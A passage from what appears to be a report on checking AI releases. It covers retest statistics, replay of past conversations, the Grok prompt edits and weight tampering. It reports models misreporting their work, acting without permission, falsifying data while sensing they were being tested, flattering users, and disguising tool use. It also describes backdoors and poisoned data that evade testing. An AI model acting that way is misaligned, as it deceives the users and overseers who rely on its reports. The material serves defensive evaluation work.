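where p is the old rate. The drift figure is b + f, so it counts improvements as if they were damage. In the Llama example it is 16.8%, while b is only 3.3%. A company that wants to call a change small should set a limit on b, and it should choose that limit before it sees the results. It should also report b separately for each serious kind of harm, since an average can hide a large change.

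Some answers will change even when the model's overall behaviour barely does. Kaya's 8-bit copies complied about as often as the originals, but when the start of the answer was supplied, the judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, which were borderline cases. The company therefore needs a second comparison, for example between the original and an 8-bit copy, to see how large b is when behaviour has barely changed.

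Whether a test detects a shift in behaviour also depends on its prompts. A test made up only of blunt harmful requests would not have shown the stereotypes in Qwen's open answers. Borderline requests and known jailbreaks are the most likely to reveal a shift. The set should also include prompts that call for long answers and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

A good result covers only the version that the company tested. To treat a type of change as small, such as a monthly update to how a model formats its answers, the company needs a record of similar changes to similar models. Suppose it has made 20 such updates and b stayed under the limit every time. By the same reasoning as for test requests, the chance that the next update exceeds the limit could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 updates without exceeding the limit, that upper bound falls to 5%. For fine-tuning,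 the record should include repeat runs with different seeds, because in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues tried with LoRA, some seeds weakened refusals past the ten-point line and others didn't.

Rounding to eight bits comes closest to leaving a model's behaviour unchanged. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant shift after correction for the number of tests, and Ferrara's 8-bit versions of Qwen and Gemma gave stereotypes about as often as the originals. These results cover only five models, which is too few to settle the matter. Even if the five were a random sample, the chance that the next model shifts could still be as high as 45%. A company that plans to release an 8-bit version should still compare it with the original, which is easy because it already has both.

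## Whether a short retest catches what a late change breaks

A company may have only a few days to retest a model after a late change, so it repeats some of its tests and skips the rest. These short retests have found large faults in behaviour that companies were already measuring. They have been much worse at finding faults that were rare, that nobody had a test for, or that lay in a part of the system the tests bypassed.

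### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best recent example of a short test that worked. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an agent will help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio ran it with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. The first variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and went on helping, but the same help could have worked for a dangerous one. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that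 refused 100% with the classifiers still off.

In the variants with full production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout. If SecureBio had tested only those variants, it would have missed that one of the two layers of protection had almost disappeared. That layer matters because an attacker may find a way past the classifiers, and trusted users may get access without them.

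All the variants used the same checkpoint. They scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test, so their knowledge barely differed, while their refusal rates went from almost zero to 100%. SecureBio's summary does not explain how OpenAI changed the refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the model's refusal boundary for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. This may be the same fix.

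This fault was very easy to detect. When a model refuses only 2.1% of requests that it should always refuse, a single request has a 98% chance of exposing the problem. SecureBio also had a fixed benchmark and results from earlier models for comparison. The second result is weaker evidence because the updated variant passed the same benchmark that had exposed the fault, and OpenAI knew the earlier benchmark result when it made the fix.

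### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update looked good, but the company had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff typically tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its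 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Two changes can each look fine alone and still do harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and that each change shifts the gap 0.6 points towards the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4 points, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training starts to favour it.

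OpenAI did test the combined model, so this can't be the whole explanation. It had no launch test for sycophancy and had not told its expert testers to look for it, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. In the A/B test, the users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect from a model that flatters people. A bigger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

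The only warning came from the expert testers. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and a week later it said this was the wrong call.

When a tester is uneasy about an update, testing for the suspected problem is more practical than automatically cancelling the launch. OpenAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which users propose bad ideas, and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed those ideas. OpenAI gives no figures on how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how many good releases automatic cancellation would block.

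After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and put some updates through an "alpha" phase with users who had volunteered to give feedback. It also said it would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, a document that sets out how they should behave. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be small, but it said it would now announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

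### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, bad results on behaviour did stop an OpenAI release. On September 28, 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

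NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so the delay suggests that it has kept its promise to block a launch over such results.

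The case is less informative about short retests. In these accounts OpenAI doesn't give scores, the number of trials or a definition of the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-day retest would have found the same faults.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI withheld. But OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

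### Anthropic's postmortems

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its Claude models give worse answers without its tests detecting the problem. Neither account reports a safety failure, but safety tests could miss faults in the same ways.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes Anthropic made to its coding tool in March and April 2026. One was a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions and shipped it on April 16. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The original tests had already run for several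 weeks, so running them for longer would probably not have helped.

A second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within minutes can't trigger it.

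In the remaining case, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had correctly shown that this would make the model slightly less intelligent, but it judged the trade fair. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

The earlier account, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes faults in the serving software in August and September 2025. On August 5, the software began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers later raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others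 noticed nothing.

Another of the faults had been there for months, hidden by a workaround. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. The following August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on such things as how many requests the hardware was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If a bug like this drops the first word of a refusal, the model could start to comply instead.

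Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the damage. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Tests on separate servers would not have found the routing fault, because requests were misdirected only in production.

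### How many trials a retest needs

Even with the right test on the right servers, a company may run too few trials. Suppose a change triples a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the company tests both versions. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials for each version is roughly

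n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 7,800 trials per version, in which the company should expect about 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new.

A retest with 500 prompts would be close to useless here. The worse version would get through all of them without a failure 22% of the time, and the better one would fail at least once 39% of the time. The number of trials needed to detect a tripling grows as the failure gets rarer:

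| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 78,000 |

Smaller rises take more trials to detect. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 trials per version. If earlier tests measured the old rate precisely, the company needs to test only the new version, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% then takes about 2,900 trials.

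The same problem affects ordinary quality scores. If a model's score on 500 coding tasks fell from 70% to 67%, a standard comparison of the two totals would detect the drop only about 17% of the time. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually makes the drop easier to detect.

A company that checks for many kinds of failure also has to allow for false alarms. If it runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A stricter level for each check can bring that chance back to 5%, but detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% then takes about 14,900 trials per version.

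Automated tests can often reach these numbers, but human testers can't. Trajectory Labs made about 6,500 requests in the 74 hours it spent attacking Fable 5.1. Testers therefore tend to choose hard prompts, on which failures are common enough to count. If known jailbreaks work 10% of the time on the old version, about 60 attempts on each version can reveal a rise to 30%, though the result applies only to those jailbreaks.

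More trials don't help much if the model recognises the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this. But the model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in up to half of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

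### Replaying past conversations

Testers can make a retest larger and harder for the model to recognise as a test by taking the prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the company grades real conversations in the same way to check whether its predictions were right.

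Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series releases. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Where they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The hard prompts, which came from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A quick retest that uses only such prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary users will see, though it can still show how the model handles difficult cases.

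GPT-5.2 also rarely recognised the replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked it to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

The method's accuracy on small shifts matters more for late changes, and it did worse on those. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its real behaviour. The simulation beat an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The typical prediction across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, which is enough to hide a small change. A company might reduce the problem by running both the old and the new version through the same simulation, since an error that affects both equally would largely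 cancel out.

Some of the errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. On a service with a million replies a day, that would mean 352 cases a day instead of the predicted 17.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had done there. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the production system's, which they have since corrected. Anthropic's routing fault had escaped its tests for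 a similar reason.

The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more during a single deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during those deployments. Still, the finding is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available and not to expect a prediction to hold for months.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. An untested model with real access could leak data or damage files during the test. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave this simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was shown pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had these aids, the third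 model wrongly picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says the limit in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain no requests for a tool that didn't exist yet, and they are a poor guide to what attackers will try next. The ChatGPT experiments excluded business traffic, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so a hospital that uses the model through its own software would learn little from the results.

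The method simulates only one reply at a time. OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement when it tried longer exchanges, but the method might miss a model that becomes steadily more flattering over a conversation, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies.

It's uncertain whether replay would have caught the GPT-4o update. Many people in real conversations are looking for approval, so the sample would probably have included flattering replies, but a grader would still have had to count them as a fault. The audit is meant to find faults that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they treat this as limited evidence because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

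Outside evaluators don't have the company's conversations. When the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, so it is a useful check but a weak basis for approving a release.

### Evidence that a short retest is enough

The GPT-4o update and the Claude Code prompt both had good test results before launch, so a good retest result isn't enough to show that a late change broke nothing. A company also has to show that the retest would have given a bad result if the change had broken something.

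A company can check a short retest by running it on versions known to be faulty. After its 2025 failures, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working serving software from broken. OpenAI could likewise check whether its current retest flags the sycophantic GPT-4o. Catching a known fault is a minimum requirement, because a test written after a fault is found should be able to detect that fault again.

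A trial using faults the testers don't know about would be more convincing. One team could prepare altered versions of a system, such as a model with slightly weaker refusals, a prompt with one harmful line or a server that mishandles 0.8% of requests. A second team would run the short retest on these versions, mixed with unaltered ones. If the retest caught all of 60 planted faults, we could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of similar faults. The unaltered versions would show how often it raises a false alarm. The planted faults need to be as small and varied as real ones, or the trial will make the retest look better than it is.

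Real updates can also provide evidence if the company sometimes runs the full tests after the short one. Only updates that broke something can show what the short test misses. A hundred harmless updates that pass both would show that the short test rarely raises false alarms, but not that it detects faults. The full tests may miss the same faults, so the company should also write down its predictions before release and compare them with what happens in real use.

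When the late change is a fix, the company needs new tests as well as the old ones. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily solve the problem. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would mean testing the updated variant, with the classifiers off, on dangerous biological requests unlike those in the benchmark it had failed.

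The company should also state the smallest rise in failures that its retest could reliably detect. If the retest could detect a rise to 0.3% and the company can tolerate that rate for a few days, a clean result may be enough to begin a staged release. If a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon, a few thousand clean trials are far too few, and the company needs other evidence, such as a new test showing that the changed model lacks the necessary knowledge.

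## Changes made without approval

A company can retest a changed system only if it knows the system has changed. Sometimes it doesn't know, because someone bypassed review or because the people who made an approved change didn't foresee its effects. Both seem to have happened in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly on the social network X, so the failures were easy to see, but most of what outsiders know about their causes comes from xAI.

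### The edits of February and May

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, a user asked the chatbot to print the instructions it was following. One was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, and that the employee had seen negative posts on X and was trying to help.

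At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok bot's system prompt, according to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began telling people about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else, such as business software. xAI said the edit had circumvented its code review process, but didn't say who made it or how.

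The edit seems to have affected other topics too. When a user asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok's answer cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million. xAI attributed this to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may be because the edited prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. A company that checked only Grok's answers about South Africa would have missed this.

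Users drew attention to both edits, and xAI (2025) now lists alerts on public comments from X as one way it may identify incidents. But these edits were unusually easy to notice. Grok would print the February instruction on request, and in May it brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. If someone had made Grok slightly more willing to help with weapons, the people who benefited would have had little reason to report it. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how common unauthorized edits are.

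### The July update

xAI did not describe the July failure as unauthorized. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the Grok bot added old, discarded instructions to its prompt, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was active for 16 hours.

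The longer text of the statement, copied in *Groks instructies*, lists eleven revived instructions. xAI ran experiments to find which ones mattered and blamed three: that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Because of these instructions, Grok tended to repeat the views in the thread, including hate speech.

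xAI says it tests each new model first alone and then as part of the Grok bot, with the bot's own prompt and tools. The July update left the model as it was, but the bot was now running with a prompt that xAI had not meant to use. The engineers presumably knew that they were changing some code. They apparently didn't know that the code would change the prompt, so they had no obvious reason to repeat the tests of Grok's behaviour. A change impact analysis would have helped only if someone had traced the connection.

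Grok's behavior may instead have come from a deliberate edit. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI's revised prompt still encouraged such claims if evidence supported them. Keeping that wording fits xAI's view that the revived instructions were to blame, but the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't separate the causes. If the weekend edit contributed, stricter rules against unauthorized changes would not have helped, because xAI made that edit openly.

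### How the May reforms held up

Less than eight weeks before the July failure, xAI had promised three reforms:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

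The July failure shows a limit of the first reform. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. Automatic publishing could still have missed the problem if xAI had published only the stored prompt, because the code added the old instructions to that prompt before the full text reached the model.

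Editing the prompt is only one way to change a chatbot. In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. However, publishing prompts is useful against edits like February's. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that xAI was still regularly releasing prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X.

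Monitoring didn't work well either. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 but didn't switch the bot off until 3:13 PM, more than three hours later. It hasn't said whether the new team was working by then, or whether anyone on duty overnight had the authority to stop the bot. That authority matters because a team that has to wake a manager first will respond much more slowly.

What happened in July is a poor test of the second reform, the checks on employees. The checks were meant to stop people from editing the prompt without review. xAI did not say that anyone had skipped a review in July, so the checks could have worked as intended and made no difference.

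After the failure, xAI deleted the old instructions and retested the bot on simulations of the posts that had triggered it. It also reported adding "observability systems and pre-release processes" but did not describe them.

### Insiders, intruders and suppliers

The people behind the Grok edits did little to hide the effects, but a saboteur would probably try to. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines integrity as an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behaviour. IAPS argues that integrity gets too little attention, while companies and governments give at least some attention to keeping sensitive information secret.

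Protection against theft doesn't automatically prevent tampering. A thief has to copy the weights out of the company, but a saboteur can alter them where they are stored. In 2025 xAI's listed protections included encryption of the weights, role-based access controls, and monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfer. Six months later, xAI (2026) kept these and named insiders among the threats it plans for. It also applies the principle of least privilege, giving people only the access their work requires. The limits on access do most against tampering, because encryption won't stop an employee whose job is to save new versions of the weights, and transfer monitoring won't detect changes to a file that stays inside the company.

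An insider already has some legitimate access and, depending on the job, might be able to edit a system prompt, replace a checkpoint, loosen a classifier, or alter the data for the next round of fine-tuning. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee could. Intruders who gain administrator control may also be able to delete the records of what they did.

A compromised supplier is harder to notice because the company itself installs the harmful change. AI companies and their customers may rely on outsiders for base models, datasets, software libraries or hosting. If an attacker alters one of these at the source, the change can arrive as a routine update and receive every required approval.

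The attacker's goal also affects the chance of discovery. Banerjee distinguishes sabotage from model subversion, which means embedding specific malicious behaviours in a model. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Another is a secret loyalty, in which the model promotes someone's interests whenever it can.

Retesting may not find a backdoor even if the company suspects one. If none of the test requests meets the attacker's condition, even thousands of clean results don't show how the model behaves when one does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found it only when they had access to the weights and the training data, while a team that could only send the model questions failed. Most outside evaluators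 and almost all customers can also only send the model questions.

Inspecting training data has limits too. In experiments with small models, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean data. A company that approves each dataset separately could therefore miss the danger.

### Controls on who can change the system

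Tampering is hard to detect in a finished model, so much of the defence has to come from controlling changes as people make them. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a forum post on these threats, expresses optimism that developers can greatly reduce the risk. It argues that countermeasures already exist and that the main difficulty is getting people to learn about and use them.

With separated duties, the person who writes a change cannot also install it. Two-person approval means that a second person must agree to each change. Restricted write access leaves only a few accounts able to alter the live system. A change log records who changed what and when, and an alarm alerts staff when the live system no longer matches the approved version. If xAI's accounts are accurate, these controls would probably have had the following effects:

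| Control | February edit | May edit | July update | Compromised supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | Stopped it only if the installer read the new line | Stopped a person acting alone | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person approval | No effect if the second person missed the line, as xAI's reviewers did | Stopped it, if nobody could bypass the approval | Stopped it only if the reviewer saw the full prompt | Little effect, unless the reviewers could examine the update |
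| Restricted write access | Stopped it only if the employee had no right to edit prompts | Stopped it only if the editor had no such right | No effect | No effect |
| Change log | Identified the author afterwards | Identified the account afterwards | Showed which update came just before the failure | Showed when the update arrived |
| Alarm on unexpected edits | No effect if the edit had passed review | Alerted staff soon after 3:15 AM | Alerted staff only if it checked the full prompt | No effect if the company had approved the update |

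The February case shows why a second reviewer may not be enough. Reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful lines, two who work independently will both miss only 4%. But if both skim the same long update because they trust its author, the second will catch much less of what the first missed. Showing reviewers each prompt edit separately, with the new words marked, would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

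The weakness in May was that someone could bypass the review. Companies have good reason to keep a fast route for urgent changes. For example, OpenAI had to edit GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night. The fast route could still require approval from an on-call colleague and alert the security team whenever someone uses it. This would add a few minutes to an urgent fix and prevent anyone from making one alone without others knowing.

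For accidents like July's, the log and the alarm should cover the complete prompt that reaches the model. Such a log would have shown eleven new instructions at about 11 PM. xAI would still have needed experiments to find which instructions caused the harm, but it could have restored the previous prompt first.

Logs and alarms are also useful only if the people they are meant to catch cannot change them. The company should store the log where the engineers who edit the system cannot delete entries, and someone outside their team should receive the alerts. The alarm also needs an up-to-date list of approved changes. Otherwise it will go off at every routine update, and staff will learn to ignore it.

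Two people can still conspire, and a manager can order both of them to approve a change. These controls don't stop a company's leadership from making a harmful change. Outsiders may notice such a change in a prompt if the company publishes its prompts, but they are much less likely to notice one in the weights.

A company can guard against a compromised supplier by refusing automatic updates, staying on a fixed version and testing each new version before installing it. A content hash can then confirm that the installed file is the one the company tested, but not that the file was harmless.

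## How to show that the running system is the tested one

A company that holds a model's file can check its content hash in minutes. A customer who uses the same model through an API can't do this, because they see only a model name and the answers. An outside evaluator that tests a model before release has a similar problem if it later wants to know whether the public is using the same version.

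*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) formally defines when a model's name is stable. Let i be the model's public name, and let r(i; c) be the configuration that name refers to in context c, such as a particular date, country or customer account. The name is stable over a set of contexts if r(i; c) is the same in all of them. A safety claim that relies on an unstable name may be true of the system someone tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether they are using that system.

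### Hashing the weights

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code called a hash, usually written as 64 characters. Two different files could in theory have the same hash, but this is so unlikely that engineers ignore it. A tester can record the hash of the weights file with the test results, and anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash.

Matching hashes show that the two files are identical. They don't show that a server has loaded the file, and with a closed model outsiders have to trust the company to report the hash correctly. A mismatch doesn't show how large the change is. An 8-bit copy that behaves almost exactly like the original has a different hash, and so does a copy trained to help with weapons.

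The hash of the weights also covers only one part of the system. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem. Those updates don't change the weights, so a matching hash can't show whether the running system includes them.

### A signed list of the configuration

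To cover the rest of the system, a company can hash each part separately, including the tokenizer, system prompt, classifiers and serving software. It then lists the hashes and hashes the list, which gives one code for the whole configuration. Finally, it signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that nobody has altered it since.

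Suppose the weights stay the same but the system prompt changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the API and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells it to engage even-handedly. Imagine that a tester measures the 60.2% and the company later deletes that instruction. If the instruction explains the whole difference, the rate falls to 41.4%. The two lists might look like this, with invented and shortened codes:

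| Part | Tested version | Running version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Tokenizer | 41c7 | 41c7 |
| System prompt | b20e | 6d95 |
| Safety classifier | e8d1 | e8d1 |
| Serving software | 07ba | 07ba |
| Whole list | 5c62 | f41d |

The prompt has changed, so someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the tested system was still running. Comparing the full list would show the change, but not what the new prompt contains or what effect it has.

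Signing makes it hard for the company to deny that it issued the list. But the company could still sign one list and run something else, perhaps by accident. The stored prompt can match the approved version while other code changes what reaches the model, as happened with Grok in July.

Signed records are also useful inside a company. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a release gate that verifies signatures and records of a file's origin, scans the file, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. A gate like this could stop an engineer from releasing the wrong checkpoint by mistake. Customers learn nothing from it unless the company shares the records.

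A provider can also sign individual answers. *AEX* (2026) proposes attaching a signed statement to each ordinary API response to link the request to the output. A reseller that alters the request or the answer would sign a record of the change. The customer would know who vouches for the answer, but would still have to trust the signer about which model produced it.

### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, part of the evidence comes from the chip instead of the company. The chip encrypts the memory of a sealed area of the computer, called a trusted execution environment, so that the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The chip also holds a secret key, designed to be impossible to extract, and uses it to sign a measurement (essentially a hash) of the software that started inside the sealed area.

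Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to link a model's test results to its later answers:

1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a measurement of the image together with that key.
2. The model's owner and the auditor check the signature and the measurement. The owner then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material.
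3. The environment hashes the weights and the tests, runs the tests, and publishes a signed record linking both hashes to the score.
4. When a user connects, a new environment fetches that record and loads the model. It stops if the weights have a different hash.
5. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the weights, the score, the user's prompt and the answer.

The user learns that the answer came from the weights that produced the score, without seeing the weights or trusting the company that runs the server. The user must still trust the chip's maker. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, also lists known attacks on sealed environments, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

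The signed statement must also cover the system prompt to reveal the changed prompt in the example. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes such a statement, which certifies that a particular model produced an output from particular inputs under a particular system prompt. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which a program checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against fixed hashes before the model can load.

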